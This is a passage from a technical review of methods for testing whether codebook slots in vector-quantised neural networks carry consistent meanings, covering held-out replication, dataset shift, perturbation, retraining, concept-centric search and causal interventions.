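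The reference set yielded 16,304 candidate associations, of which 14,002 could be tested on the held-out images. An association counted as replicated if it went in the same direction as in the reference set, met a confidence-interval criterion and survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Of those tested, 9,220 (65.85%) replicated. For objects in the local region, the rate was 83.01% in layer 1 and 84.94% in layer 13, so it must have been lower for the other two definitions.

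Chance can't explain 9,220 replications out of 14,002. If none of the associations existed, a 95% interval on new data would lie entirely on the predicted side of zero only 2.5% of the time, giving about 350 replications, and fewer after the correction. The paper doesn't say whether the intervals allow for several positions coming from the same image, which could make them too narrow, but only a very large error would turn 350 into 9,220.

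The 4,782 associations that failed weren't necessarily false, either. The held-out set is less than half the size of the reference set, so a weak association with a rare object could easily fail to reach significance there.

The number of meanings behind the 9,220 associations is harder to determine, because the same slot and object can count up to three times, once for each definition of presence. An association can also be negative, meaning that the slot fires less often when the object is present. The 16 slots in one choice divide all the positions among them, so if one slot takes more than its share of giraffes, the other 15 must together take less. One preference for giraffes could therefore produce several associations.

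### A giraffe slot that mostly fires without giraffes

The strongest of the paper's 15 examples is the giraffe slot (layer 1, choice 75, slot 10). Its association with giraffes is reproducible and large (21.70% against a baseline of 2.37%), but most of its hits show no giraffe.

Part of this is unavoidable. If giraffe images supply 2.37% of all positions, a slot that takes one position in sixteen can't get above 38%, even if it takes every position in those images. The probabilities in the other examples are also low, with none above 22% except for a slot linked to people. That slot reaches 63.25%, but the baseline for people is 53.60%, so the slot number adds little to the baseline guess.

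Nearby slots hint at what else slot 10 may encode. In the same choice, slot 9 is associated with horses (10.06%, against a baseline of 2.23%) and slot 11 with zebras (10.62%, against 1.63%). Slot numbers in Lngram v2 record the signs of four learned projections, and slots 9, 10 and 11 share two of the four. The shared signs might correspond to something like large grazing animals, while the other two separate the species imperfectly. Or slot 10 might encode several unrelated things, including giraffes. Finding out would require examining slot 10's hits that don't contain giraffes, and the paper shows none.

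The 21.70% is also less certain than it looks, because Zheng and colleagues chose their examples partly for their high probabilities on the held-out images. This tends to favour slots whose probabilities were high on those images by chance. A third set of images would give an unbiased figure.

All 15 baselines in the paper correspond to whole numbers of images out of 3,000, with 71 for giraffes. They look like the plain frequency of each object. If so, the control for position and source hardly changed them, and all the held-out evidence about giraffes comes from 71 images, however many positions selected the slot.

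### Reading the whole signature

If single slots identify concepts this poorly, the information may be in their combination. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a reader that receives only a token's signature, the list of its 128 slot numbers. The reader finds the ten reference documents whose signatures differ from the token's in the fewest places, and predicts a concept from how many of the ten contain it.

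They scored the predictions by average precision. This score ranks the held-out cases from most to least likely to contain the concept, calculates the precision at the rank of each true case, and averages the results. It is 1 if all the true cases come first. For comparison, they ran the same kind of search on the continuous hidden state from which the model computes the signature, and also made predictions from nothing but position and image source. The share of excess average precision retained is

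(signature − position and source) / (hidden state − position and source)

| Layer | Concept is | Hidden state | Signature | Position and source | Excess retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the captions | 0.240 | 0.200 | 0.017 | 82.21% |
| 1 | In the local region | 0.470 | 0.397 | 0.008 | 84.10% |
| 1 | Anywhere in the image | 0.318 | 0.274 | 0.039 | 84.27% |
| 13 | In the captions | 0.207 | 0.153 | 0.017 | 71.46% |
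| 13 | In the local region | 0.403 | 0.268 | 0.008 | 65.77% |
| 13 | Anywhere in the image | 0.286 | 0.222 | 0.039 | 73.84% |

The signature evidently keeps most of what this kind of search can find in the hidden state, especially in the earlier layer. But the search does only modestly well on the hidden state itself, so a high percentage can still mean low precision. In layer 1, a signature that retains 84.27% of the excess has an average precision of only 0.274.

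To test whether the result was due to chance, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the reference signatures between documents 500 times, under the same position and source conditions, and scored the reader again each time. The real score was higher than all 500 shuffled scores in all six settings. This gives p = 1/501, or about 0.002, because the usual formula counts the real arrangement along with the 500 shuffled ones.

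These permutations support conclusions about the reader as a whole, not about any single slot label. The same number would be too few to test every label with Holm's method. With 14,002 tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0000036, which takes about 280,000 permutations.

A second reader used each slot separately. For each concept, it added up how much each of the token's 128 slots had raised or lowered that concept's probability on the reference set, counting a slot as zero if the evidence for its effect was too weak. This reader retained between 31.79% and 54.82% of the excess. Average precision was between 2.02 and 12.32 times as high with all 128 slots as with only the slot that had the strongest effect.

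The paper concludes that much of the meaning lies in joint configurations of slots, which separate labels can't capture. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combinations, because the two readers differ in more than their access to them. The sum weights every slot's effect equally, so if twenty slots respond to the same patch of grass, it counts the grass twenty times. A third reader that still adds up single-slot effects, but learns a weight for each, might close some of the gap without using combinations.

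### One dataset or several?

*Lngram v2* claims in its abstract that associations are stable "across datasets", but its evidence for slot meanings comes from a single split of COCO. This supports only the weaker claim that they are stable across images within one dataset, because both parts of the split share COCO's biases. For example, if most giraffes in COCO stand in dry grass, a slot for dry grass would still look like a giraffe slot on the held-out images, but not on a collection of toy giraffes.

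Researchers found a similar problem in BERT, a language model with no codebook. A neuron could seem to stand for one simple idea when it was responding to something much more complicated, and weighted combinations of neurons could mislead in the same way. The apparent meaning changed with the dataset that supplied the sentences. The researchers traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal vectors and partly to the corpora, which contain only a small part of the variety English allows. A neuron that responds to a broad range of sentences will seem specialised if the corpus contains only one narrow kind from that range.

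Sampling randomly from all of a slot's hits avoids the bias of reading only the top examples, but it doesn't help show whether the slot's meaning holds on new data, because the sample can only be as varied as the corpus.

A slot's precision can fall sharply in a new corpus even if the slot hasn't changed. Suppose slot 17, labelled "water", takes 80% of all water patches, 80% of all clear-sky patches and nothing else. In a collection of beach photographs, 18% of patches show water and 2% show clear sky, so 90% of the slot's hits are water. In a collection of rooftop photographs, the proportions are reversed and only 10% of its hits are water. The slot's recall for water is 80% in both collections. Comparing recall for each kind of content therefore shows whether the slot behaves differently or receives a different mixture. Here, the label should have been something like "flat blue area" from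 the start.

A model that generates images or sound is another source of unfamiliar inputs. *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree* (2026) examines a related problem in variational autoencoders, networks that encode inputs as vectors and generate new outputs from vectors drawn from a fixed distribution. The paper analyses two rules, one for writing and one for reading, that each assign a slot number to the same vector. How often the two rules agree can differ between encoded data and vectors drawn from the fixed distribution. Researchers who worked out a label on photographs should therefore test it separately on the model's own output before anyone uses it to describe or steer generation.

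### Small changes to the input

A researcher can also make new data by altering old inputs without changing what they show. If adding a little noise to a picture of water moves a patch to a different slot, "water" can't fully explain the patch's original assignment.

*Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) applies such a test to an image classifier whose memory slots hold feature vectors from training images. The classifier compares each input with every slot and retrieves a weighted mixture of the slots, whereas a codebook selects a single slot. The "top slot" here is the one with the largest weight. The researchers either added noise to images from CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object, 32 pixels across) or covered part of each image with a square.

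Covering part of the picture or adding noise quickly changed which slot ranked first. When a square 16 pixels wide covered a quarter of the picture, the new top slot was among the original top five less than 20% of the time. With noise at a standard deviation of 0.05, the figure was about 20%. But the vectors in the old and new top slots stayed similar, with an average cosine above 0.90 even when the square was 20 by 20 pixels, and about 0.70 at the strongest noise level of 0.30. The researchers conclude that the model switches between neighbouring slots with similar meanings.

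This would be reassuring if the cosine between two randomly chosen slots were much lower, but the paper doesn't report that baseline. Feature vectors in a network often share a common direction, which raises the cosine between any two of them. The paper's class labels also give some reason for doubt. In the last layer, the top slot came from the same class as the input in only 30.87% of cases for the memory of local patches and 36.32% for the memory of whole images, compared with 10% by chance. Since the top slot usually belongs to the wrong class already, moving to a similar slot doesn't guarantee much about content.

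The paper's default training recipe blends images and their labels, and the model doesn't write blended images to its memory by class. The default models therefore have no stored examples in these slots unless the researchers fill them in a separate pass, which the description of the perturbation test doesn't mention.

With a codebook, the test is easier to interpret because each position has one definite slot. For each hit, the researcher makes several altered copies and records how often they change slots and, just as important, which slots they move to. If noise moves water from slot 17 to slot 40, and slot 40 also holds water, the codebook has split water across two slots, but the label "water" is still correct for both. If the copies move to a slot that holds roads, slot 17 needs a narrower label, perhaps "smooth water". The baseline is how often two unrelated hits land in slots with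 the same label.

Hits with a small margin over the runner-up slot will be the first to switch slots. Reporting the results by margin shows whether the instability affects the whole slot or only its low-margin hits.

### Further training

If training continues, the encoder and the codebook both change, so the labels may become outdated. Zheng and colleagues measured how often the same inputs mapped to the same slots at neighbouring checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

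The researchers compared two models that process both images and text. Keye2B was already well trained when they added the memory. The other model, which they assembled from an existing image model and an existing language model, was still learning to connect the two. Both processed the same 48 COCO documents with the same question. To separate changes in the network from changes in the slot-choosing projections, they used the final checkpoint's projections throughout and switched off the memory's output.

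In layer 13, Keye2B made the same choice for 92.46% of slots at image positions, compared with 77.02% for the newly assembled model. The 95% interval for the difference, found by resampling documents, was 15.2 to 15.7 percentage points. The two models were closer at text positions, with 91.63% for Keye2B and 89.71% for the newly assembled model. When each checkpoint used its own projections, agreement at image positions fell to 88.18% for Keye2B and 71.22% for the newly assembled model.

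When a memory row's address combines three consecutive slot numbers, a change in any one of them changes the address, so small changes in single slots add up. At image positions in layer 13, 79.45% of these addresses stayed the same in Keye2B and 47.54% in the new model. Cubing the single-slot rates gives similar figures (79% and 46%), so the changes seem to be spread fairly evenly rather than concentrated in a few runs of tokens.

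Because of this instability, Zheng and colleagues add the memory only in the middle of training, once the model's internal vectors have settled. For the same reason, it makes sense to label slots only once the model is mature. Most labels could probably then be kept until the next checkpoint, but half of the three-slot addresses would already be out of date. The comparison covers only neighbouring checkpoints, and drift over a whole training run could be larger.

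When average agreement is 92%, some slots may have kept all their inputs while others lost most of theirs, so any particular label may no longer hold. A researcher can check each slot by dividing the number of positions in both its old and new activating sets by the number in either. If the overlap is low, running the new encoder with the old codebook shows whether the encoder or the codebook changed.

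### A new random seed

Retraining the same network from a different random starting point is a tougher test. Slot 17 in one run usually has no special connection with slot 17 in another, because renumbering a codebook changes neither the network's output nor its loss. *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree* argues more generally that nothing in a standard training report reveals whether two codebooks agree.

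One can match slots between the two networks by running both over the same corpus and comparing the slots' activating sets. In this example, two runs have three slots each, and the table shows how 100 image patches fall into them.

| | Run 2, slot 1 | Run 2, slot 2 | Run 2, slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, slot 1 | 2 | 38 | 0 |
| Run 1, slot 2 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Run 1, slot 3 | 1 | 14 | 15 |

When slots are matched by number, the runs agree on only 2 + 3 + 15 = 20 patches. Matching slot 1 in the first run with slot 2 in the second, and slot 2 with slot 1, raises the agreement to 38 + 27 + 15 = 80 patches. For larger codebooks, a standard assignment algorithm finds the matching with the highest total agreement.

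The 80% needs a baseline too. Two unrelated codebooks with slots of these sizes would agree on about 36% of patches under the same matching. Because the algorithm searches for the best pairs among thousands of small slots, it will always find some that look convincing by chance. A researcher should therefore match the slots on one half of the corpus and measure agreement on the other.

One-to-one matching can hide the fact that a slot has split. In the example, half of the inputs in the first run's slot 3 went to slot 3 in the second run, and almost all the rest went to slot 2. If the first run's slot 3 held boats, the second run may have a slot for some boats and group the others with water. The label "boat" would still fit the smaller slot, but that slot would no longer contain most of the boats.

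This question remains open for Lngram v2. Zheng and colleagues trained Keye2B with three seeds to compare benchmark scores, but analysed the slots of only one model.

### A decision procedure

The cheapest tests should come first, because a label that fails on held-out documents isn't worth retraining a network for.

1. Before reading any hits, divide the documents into one part for finding labels and another for testing them. Write the label as a rule that someone else could apply, and decide what precision would justify it. If two people who apply the rule often disagree, there is no label to test yet.
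2. Count the documents in the test part that contain at least one hit. If there are only a handful, the verdict is "unknown" and not "meaningless". More text may settle the question.
3. Calculate the precision and its interval, resampling by document, and compare it with how common the label is in the whole corpus. If the interval includes that frequency, drop the label. If precision is clearly above the frequency but too low for a name, as with the giraffe slot, report an association.
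4. Correct for every pair of slot and label that went through the test. A label that passes alone but fails after correction is a candidate, which the researcher can test again by itself on fresh documents.
5. Repeat the measurement on a different kind of corpus. If the label fails there, it describes the slot only on the first corpus, and the name should say so. If recall hasn't changed for any kind of content, look for a broader label that fits both.
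6. Alter the inputs without changing their content. If they move to slots with the same label, keep the label but treat those slots as a group. If they move to slots with other labels, the original label leaves out something that the choice depends on.
7. Test a later checkpoint or a new seed only if the claim extends beyond one trained model. Failure at a later checkpoint means that the labels need updating. Failure with a new seed means that the meaning belongs to one training run, but the label can still be correct for the model that the researcher tested.

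## Why do many slots have no single meaning?

A label may fail on new data because the researcher chose the wrong words, but for many slots no short label would have passed. The main report of this comes from Eaton and colleagues, who examined the slots of an agent that plays Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources.

The agent, IRIS, learns a model of the game and uses it to predict what will happen next. A VQ-VAE turns each frame into slot numbers from a codebook of 512 slots, and a transformer predicts the next frame's slot numbers from the current ones and the agent's action. If each slot stood for an object, a person could read these predictions directly.

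Eaton and colleagues recorded 127,434 steps over 714 episodes from the trained agent. For each slot that the model selected in a frame, they masked the other slots and used Grad-CAM, an attribution method that combines a layer's activations with its gradients, to produce a heatmap of the pixels most closely associated with the slot. They cropped the frame to each bright region above a minimum size and embedded the crops with ResNet50, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. A slot's score was the mean cosine similarity between its crops' embeddings and the average of those embeddings. As a baseline, they scored randomly chosen crops and averaged the scores over ten trials.

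Most slots scored close to the baseline, and the best few scored much higher. A plot of the crops from the ten best slots with at least 500 crops each showed tight clusters for only a handful of these slots. Some slots formed several clusters, as a slot with more than one meaning would.

The crops gave a similar impression. To avoid picking flattering examples, the researchers chose slots by frequency rank and printed eight random crops for each. Slot 46, the second most frequent, consistently showed the numbers in the player's inventory. The eleventh most frequent slot and one near the median had some similar crops but no clear subject. Among the most consistent slots, slot 0 showed stone, slot 360 grass and slot 192 water, although two of the eight water crops didn't fit. Only a handful of slots were nearly as consistent as these.

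An appendix describes a search for meaning in pairs of slots. Each pair's co-occurrence rate is the number of times the two slots appear together divided by the average number of times each is used. The highest rate was about 18%, for slots 344 and 424. In the frames where they appeared together, each slot's crops were very consistent, and the same was true of slots 273 and 507. However, each pair appeared together in only about 0.1% of frames, or roughly 130. For slots 344 and 424, all of these frames came from one episode, and an average episode has 178 frames. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so the crops may be alike only because they show one scene.

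### Is the probe at fault?

Eaton and colleagues dropped the 90% of Grad-CAM heatmaps that were all zeros. The remaining 205,231 heatmaps cover 477 slots. That implies about two million heatmaps originally, or 16 per frame, with fewer than two per frame left. Standard Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so an empty heatmap doesn't show that the slot was idle. The scores therefore describe only the tenth of uses with nonzero heatmaps, and a slot could be consistent in the other nine tenths.

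The surviving heatmaps may also reflect location more than content. Each slot's heatmaps generally highlighted the same part of the screen, especially if the slot was frequent. Crafter shows the inventory in a fixed place while the landscape moves with the player. A probe that always returned the same region would find consistent inventory numbers and varied landscape, whatever the slots encoded. This casts some doubt even on slot 46.

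Another problem is that ResNet50 learned from photographs, while Crafter's world consists of small, simple drawings. If ResNet50 embeds drawn grass and drawn sand almost identically, even a perfect grass slot will score close to random. Its last hidden layer also has no negative entries, so the cosine between two crops can't fall below zero, and unrelated crops may score quite high.

To test how serious this is, the researcher could run a positive control by scoring crops known to contain only water in the same way. If they scored barely higher than random crops, the low scores of most slots would not be evidence that those slots lack a single meaning. ResNet50 evidently detects some differences, since a few slots scored higher than the rest, and the crops that people can inspect mostly agree with its scores. But those crops also depend on Grad-CAM.

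If the probe is at fault, the study no longer establishes that most of the agent's slots lack a consistent meaning. It still shows that researchers did not easily find readable slots with standard tools. The study's argument about training also holds, because it follows from what the loss rewards. Crafter records what each tile contains, so researchers could run a better test by using those records as labels and calculating precision, recall and mutual information without Grad-CAM or ResNet50.

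A later bachelor's thesis, *On Learning Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, 2025), partly avoids these problems. It studied the same agent design, IRIS, on Atari games with two other probes. For the first, Lu grouped similar codebook vectors and displayed the images the decoder produced when slots changed. For the second, Lu trained random forests (collections of decision trees) to predict object properties from the slot numbers, then measured which grid positions mattered to the predictions.

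The two probes gave different results, which Lu attributes to limitations of the first. The displays still showed that a single slot tended to encode changes in several places in the picture, and that its effect could depend on the other slots. A change in one property of an object usually involved several slots together. Because these observations come from a visual tool, we can't use them to judge how common mixed slots are, but they agree with Eaton and colleagues' explanation.

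### Why training produces mixed slots

They attribute this to the agent learning to rebuild the whole frame from a combination of slots, which can favour mixed slots. Suppose, for example, that a model has two positions, two slots and four equally common scenes.

| Scene | Slot at position 1 | Slot at position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 | 1 |
| Grass | 1 | 2 |
| Sand | 2 | 1 |
| Road | 2 | 2 |

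The decoder can rebuild all four scenes perfectly because each has its own pair of slot numbers. But only half of slot 1's hits are water, and the rest are split between grass and sand. If slot 1 always meant water and slot 2 always meant grass, the model would have no code left for sand or road. The reconstruction loss therefore favours encoding scenes as combinations of slots over giving each slot a single meaning.

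With 16 positions and 512 slots per position, there are 2^144 possible combinations of slots. If each slot encoded its own concept, the model would use few of these combinations, because many combinations of concepts never occur in the game.

Many slots lack a single meaning partly because of the encoder's field of view. Eaton and colleagues point out that their convolutional network is deep enough for every position's vector to depend on the entire frame, so the slot in the top left corner can carry information about the bottom right. Even if the encoder were strictly local, each of the 16 positions would cover a sixteenth of the frame and often contain several kinds of tile. A slot might then mean "water above, grass below, a tree on the left", which a reader would not guess from eight crops.

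Common inputs also dominate some slots. *Decoupled Residual Quantization for Robust Semantic IDs in Recommendation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in systems that recommend products or videos. A few popular items supply most of the training updates, so the codebook vectors move towards them. Rare items then have no slot nearby and are assigned to the popular items' slots. Other slots receive too few updates to become useful.

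To measure the damage, they calculate how many equally used, well-separated slots would behave like the actual codebook:

K_eff = 1 / Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ πⱼ exp(−‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² / 4σ²)

Here πᵢ is the share of inputs that go to slot i, cᵢ is its vector, and σ is the amount of noise the system should tolerate. K_eff is lower when inputs are spread unevenly across slots or when slot vectors lie close together.

On more than 15 million short videos, the first codebook of a standard residual quantiser had 4,096 slots but a K_eff of only 455. Updating the codebook with running averages and reviving dead slots raised K_eff to 3,668, so much of the loss was avoidable. But K_eff doesn't measure meaning, and a codebook that uses every slot equally could still mix unrelated videos in each one. The result comes from a single private dataset.

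A frequently used slot can still have a coherent meaning. A slot for sky, blank wall and fog may be a sensible group of smooth, pale areas, even though it doesn't match one type of object. MemCode's most used slots could be of this kind. In the Crafter data, by contrast, the most frequent slot accounts for just over 1%, so filler is probably not the main cause there, unless most of it was in the discarded heatmaps.

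### Too few slots or too many

Adding slots should separate contents that share one, but it can also spread one content over several slots. *Improving Autoregressive Visual Generation with Cluster-Oriented Token Prediction* (2025) tested VQGAN, an image generator with a codebook, by replacing each patch's codebook vector with a similar one. The decoded image hardly changed, so several slots can evidently do nearly the same job. Labelling groups of neighbouring slots may therefore work better than labelling each slot separately.

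Merging neighbours doesn't help if the codebook separates the wrong things. In *Parametric Multimodal User Memory*, Li and Shi (2026) encountered this problem with a memory for recognising people. A face encoder turned each photo into a vector, and a codebook replaced the vector with one slot. The system had to recognise registered people in later photos, taken at another age or in different light.

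Two different people shared a slot 8.7% of the time with 16 slots and 2.4% of the time with 128. But two photos of the same person also reached the same slot less often, in 20% of cases instead of 33%.

The next table shows the results for 300 registered people after 100,000 further training steps. Recall here is the share of photos for which the system named the right person.

| Slots | Recall | Photo reached the correct slot |
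|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.057 | 0.43 |
| 256 | 0.064 | 0.51 |
| 512 | 0.070 | 0.42 |
| 1,024 | 0.070 | 0.54 |

Comparing the encoder's original vectors gave a recall of 0.73, so the codebook lost information that the encoder had preserved. A stronger face encoder didn't help.

The collision rate largely explains the recall of 0.057 at 128 slots. At a rate of 2.4%, each person shares a slot with about seven of the other 299, so even the correct slot holds about eight people. Choosing among them at random would give a recall of 0.43 / 8.2, or about 0.05, close to the observed value. If the codebook had spread people evenly over the 128 slots, the collision rate would have been 0.8%. The actual rate is what 42 equally used slots would produce.

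Li and Shi attribute the failure at larger sizes to fragmentation. That fits the change from 16 to 128 slots but not the rest of the table. Between 128 and 1,024 slots, the share of photos that reached the correct slot didn't fall steadily and was highest at 1,024. If the final choice was random within a slot, a recall of 0.070 implies that nearly eight people still shared each slot, even though 1,024 slots are more than enough to give all 300 people their own. The extra slots apparently did little to separate people, perhaps because most went unused.

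Li and Shi conclude that any such bottleneck discards what the encoder preserved. Their experiment supports this for a single slot per face, but it is weaker evidence about several slots in parallel, since the full signature in Lngram v2 retained far more information than separate slots did. They also did not test whether the eight or so people in a slot had something in common. A slot could be easy to label, for example if it contained only bearded men with glasses, even if it were useless for telling those men apart.

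### Concepts spread over many slots

If a concept is spread over several slots, it makes sense to start from the concept and look for its slots. *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) does this with a method called CORTEX, applied to a VQGAN that has 16,384 slots and builds each image from a 16 by 16 grid of slot numbers.

Counting the slots that appear most often in pictures of a dog isn't enough, because many of them draw grass or sky. Yang and colleagues instead generated a million images covering the 1,000 ImageNet categories and trained a classifier to recognise the category from the grid of codebook vectors. The best version was right 53% of the time. For each image, they calculated how strongly the classifier's output depended on the vector at each position:

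importance = max over k of |∂p / ∂Eₖ|

Here p is the probability of the category and Eₖ is the k-th entry of the vector at that position. They averaged the gradient over several slightly noisy copies of the grid before taking the maximum. They kept the 20 most important slots from each image and used the 100 slots that recurred most often across a category's images as the explanation of that category.

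To test these sets, they covered the corresponding patches in new images and ran four ordinary image classifiers on them. The comparison set contained the 100 most frequent slots in each category.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | After masking CORTEX slots | After masking frequent slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 55.6% | 10.2% | 13.4% |
| ResNet50 | 56.1% | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 58.0% | 22.0% | 24.8% |
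| ViT-B/16 | 59.0% | 49.5% | 51.7% |

Masking the slots chosen by CORTEX lowered classifier accuracy more than masking the most frequent slots, even though it covered fewer patches (about 42 of 256, compared with 64), so CORTEX's slots are evidently better chosen. But the four classifiers give different estimates of how much the masking removed. ViT-B/16 still classified about half of the images correctly, so most of what it needed must have remained. Part of the large drop for the other classifiers may come from their difficulty with covered patches rather than from the loss of the concept.

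A slot can belong to the set that explains "candle" without itself meaning "candle". With 1,000 categories and 100 slots each, 100,000 places must be filled from 16,384 slots, so an average slot belongs to about six sets. Yang and colleagues show one slot that marks the flame in several candle pictures and another that marks the red crown of the black grouse. These examples show what a slot does within one category. Labeling the slot itself would also require retrieving its hits from the other 999 categories.

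CORTEX can also search directly for a combination of slots. In a test on 500 images of ten kinds of bird, it changed the slots in a 4 by 4 region to make each picture look like another species. ResNet18's average probability for the new species rose from 0.016 to 0.178, while its average for the original fell from 0.795 to 0.505. Optimising continuous vectors and then moving each to its nearest slot raised the new species' probability by only 0.127. The slots CORTEX found therefore carry information that an independent classifier detects, although the original species usually still had the higher probability.

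Yang and colleagues also used slot sets to study bias in DALL-E mini, which generates images from text. They found ten slots that distinguish white doctors from black doctors and ten that do the reverse, then generated 2,000 images from a prompt that mentioned neither group. The "white" slots appeared 8.55 times per image and the "black" slots 2.32 times. When they built the sets from the five most important slots per image instead of the top 20, the figures were 4.80 and 2.35. The "white" slots appeared more often in both cases, but the size of the gap depends on how the sets are built. One set may also contain slots that are more common overall, so it would help to know how often each set appears in images of its own group.

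In some models, a slot's meaning may depend on how many times it appears. *Tokenize Image as a Set* (2025) represents an image by how many times each slot is used, ignoring the order. In its examples, images with six copies of slot 65 show birds, and images with twelve copies of slot 162 show dogs. A log that records only whether slot 65 was present would leave out the count. Because these examples were selected, we can't use them to estimate how often the pattern fails, but a researcher could test it by calculating precision separately for each count.

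### Slots that describe a correction

In residual quantisation, a later slot only corrects the error left by the earlier ones, so its meaning depends on them by design. As *HASTE* (2026) points out for codes used in recommendations, a wrong slot at an early level also changes the error that every later level has to correct.

Suppose a second-level slot has 200 hits. Of these, 100 come from inputs in a first-level slot for birds, and 90 of those are waterbirds. The other 100 come from inputs in a first-level slot for boats, and 90 of those are sailing boats. The second-level slot's purity is 45% across all its hits, but 90% within each first-level slot. The 90% is informative only if it is higher than the share already present in the first-level slot. If 88% of all inputs in the bird slot are waterbirds, the second-level slot adds almost no information.

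Reading slots conditionally soon requires too much data. With 1,024 slots at each level, there are about a million pairs of first- and second-level slots, so a corpus of 100 million positions has an average of 95 hits per pair. With three levels, there are about a billion combinations and fewer than one hit for every ten. Common combinations will still have enough hits, but most will have too few to test a label.

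Some models also share one codebook across all levels. In *Autoregressive Image Generation using Residual Quantization* (2022), the same slot can approximate the whole vector at the first level and correct a small error at the fourth. A log that omits the level would combine these uses and make the slot look more mixed than it is.

A slot in a later codebook does not always depend on every codebook before it. *Steering intonational tunes in text-to-speech synthesis* (2026) compares two speech codecs whose first codebook is trained to predict the vectors of another speech model. In the codec of a system called S2, the second codebook encodes the residual, which is what the first left out. In Mimi, the second codebook encodes the original vector, so a researcher can interpret its slots without reference to the first. From the third codebook on, both codecs encode residuals.

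### Can training give slots a meaning?

Eaton and colleagues suggest that, besides replacing vectors with slots, something in training has to align the slots with concepts. The speech results support this. Har-Tuv and colleagues' tokeniser already had a codebook, but its slots matched phonemes much better once training included a phoneme classifier.

The evidence for images is weaker. *Image Understanding Makes for A Good Tokenizer for Image Generation* (2024) compares VQGAN, whose decoder rebuilds pictures, with VQ-KD, whose decoder rebuilds the features of a network trained to understand pictures. In a plot of vectors from four ImageNet categories (golden retriever, pirate ship, valley and sea anemone), VQ-KD's vectors were grouped by category, while several categories shared the same slots in VQGAN.

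Four categories as different as these are an easy test, and a two-dimensional plot can exaggerate how well groups separate. Measuring purity over all 1,000 categories would be more convincing. The researchers also found that a network could predict VQ-KD's sequences of slot numbers more easily, even though VQ-KD used considerably more of its codebook. They attribute this to slots with related meanings appearing together, but sequences can be predictable for other reasons.

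Complete systems differ in more than their training signal, so comparing them leaves it unclear how much that signal affects what their slots mean. *Know, then Draw* (2026) allows a better comparison because it trains two codebooks of 131,072 slots on features from the same frozen image encoder. One is trained to help a decoder rebuild the picture, and the other to help a frozen language model predict text. Retrieving each slot's inputs from the same set of images and scoring their consistency would show how much the training signal changes the slots' meaning.

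Slots can align with concepts without labels for every concept. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which a modified VQ-VAE learned slots for independent factors in images. Alignment also depends on the vectors the codebook receives. Garg and colleagues found slots that distinguished a task's labels, but their vectors came from language models already fine-tuned or prompted for that task, so the vectors could separate the labels before the codebook grouped them.

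Training of this kind aligns slots only with the distinctions it rewards. Training a codebook to predict whether a film review is positive rewards separating praise from criticism, but not separating praise for the acting from praise for the music. A slot could therefore have perfect purity for "positive" and still contain praise for every aspect of the film.

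## Does the model use a slot in the way its label says?

Retrieved inputs show only that a slot correlates with its label. Even if slot 17 receives every input in a corpus that shows water, it may have no effect on the output, for example because the neighbouring slots already determine the picture. Researchers can test this by intervening on the slot, rerunning the rest of the network and comparing the outputs.

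### Four interventions and their controls

The table shows how each intervention would test the label "water" on slot 17.

| Intervention | Result that supports the label | What no change could mean | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace slot 17 with a grass slot | Water turns into grass | Other positions or layers carry the same information | Replace it with another water slot |
| Force slot 17 on where the input shows something else | Water appears | The slot has an effect only alongside certain others | Force on an unrelated slot that is about as common |
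| Remove slot 17 | Water disappears and the rest of the picture stays | Other slots make up for the loss | Remove an unrelated slot that is about as common |
| Replace the slot's vector with noise | Water disappears | The network needs some vector there, but not this one | Use a real vector from another input |

Forcing a slot on shows whether it can produce water. Removing the slot tests whether the model's output depends on it, and a slot can pass one test but fail the other. For example, if ten slots can each produce water, removing one may change nothing.

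Removing slot 17 is complicated because the decoder needs a vector at every position. One option is to substitute a vector of zeros, but the decoder may never have received one in training, so a ruined picture could be due to the unusual input rather than the loss of slot 17. Another option is to block slot 17 and let the encoder select the next-best slot. The decoder then gets the kind of vector it received in training, but the replacement may be another water slot.

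Controls separate the effect of changing a slot's content from the disturbance that any replacement causes. Suppose a detector finds water in 80 of 100 generated pictures. It finds water in 20 after the researcher replaces slot 17 with a grass slot, and in 74 after the researcher replaces it with another water slot instead. The disturbance then accounts for about 6 of the 60 pictures that lost water, and the difference in content accounts for the other 54.

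Codebooks are convenient for such tests. Tamkin and colleagues point out that steering an ordinary network by adding a vector requires trying different lengths for it. A codebook vector already has the length that the network normally receives. The combination of vectors can still be unfamiliar, for example if a slot for water appears in the middle of a kitchen.

### Swapping states in a finite-state machine

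Tamkin and colleagues ran the most complete early test of this kind in 2023. Their digit strings came from a finite-state machine with 100 states. Each state has 10 randomly chosen, equally likely successors, so the model has to identify the current state to predict what can follow.

They analysed a four-layer transformer that selects one slot per codebook, with codebooks on both its attention heads and its feed-forward layers. In the last three feed-forward layers, they found some slots that fire on the second digit of a particular state and others that fire on a particular digit after a particular state. There are 686 possible combinations of state and following digit, but each layer has only 128 neurons, so it can't give every combination its own neuron.

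The state slots detected states with an average precision of 97.1%. For each slot, the researchers also searched for the neuron that detected the same state most precisely, with its threshold set to match the slot's recall. These neurons averaged 70.5%. The 97.1% covers only slots that the researchers had already identified as state slots. The codebook also contains slots in which they could find no pattern.

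They then replaced the state slots with those of another state and measured how far the model's next-digit prediction was from the one that suits the new state. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled so that the distance before the swap is 1, and averaged it over 500 random transitions. Swapping the slots in the feed-forward layers together moved the prediction almost entirely to the new state. The slots for a state plus a digit had an even stronger effect.

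A partial fall in this score would be weak evidence. The ten successors of a state begin with about seven different digits, so the predictions for two states overlap. If the swap had only erased the state and left all ten digits equally likely, the score would have fallen to roughly 0.6. The nearly complete shift shows that the swap gave the model a specific new state.

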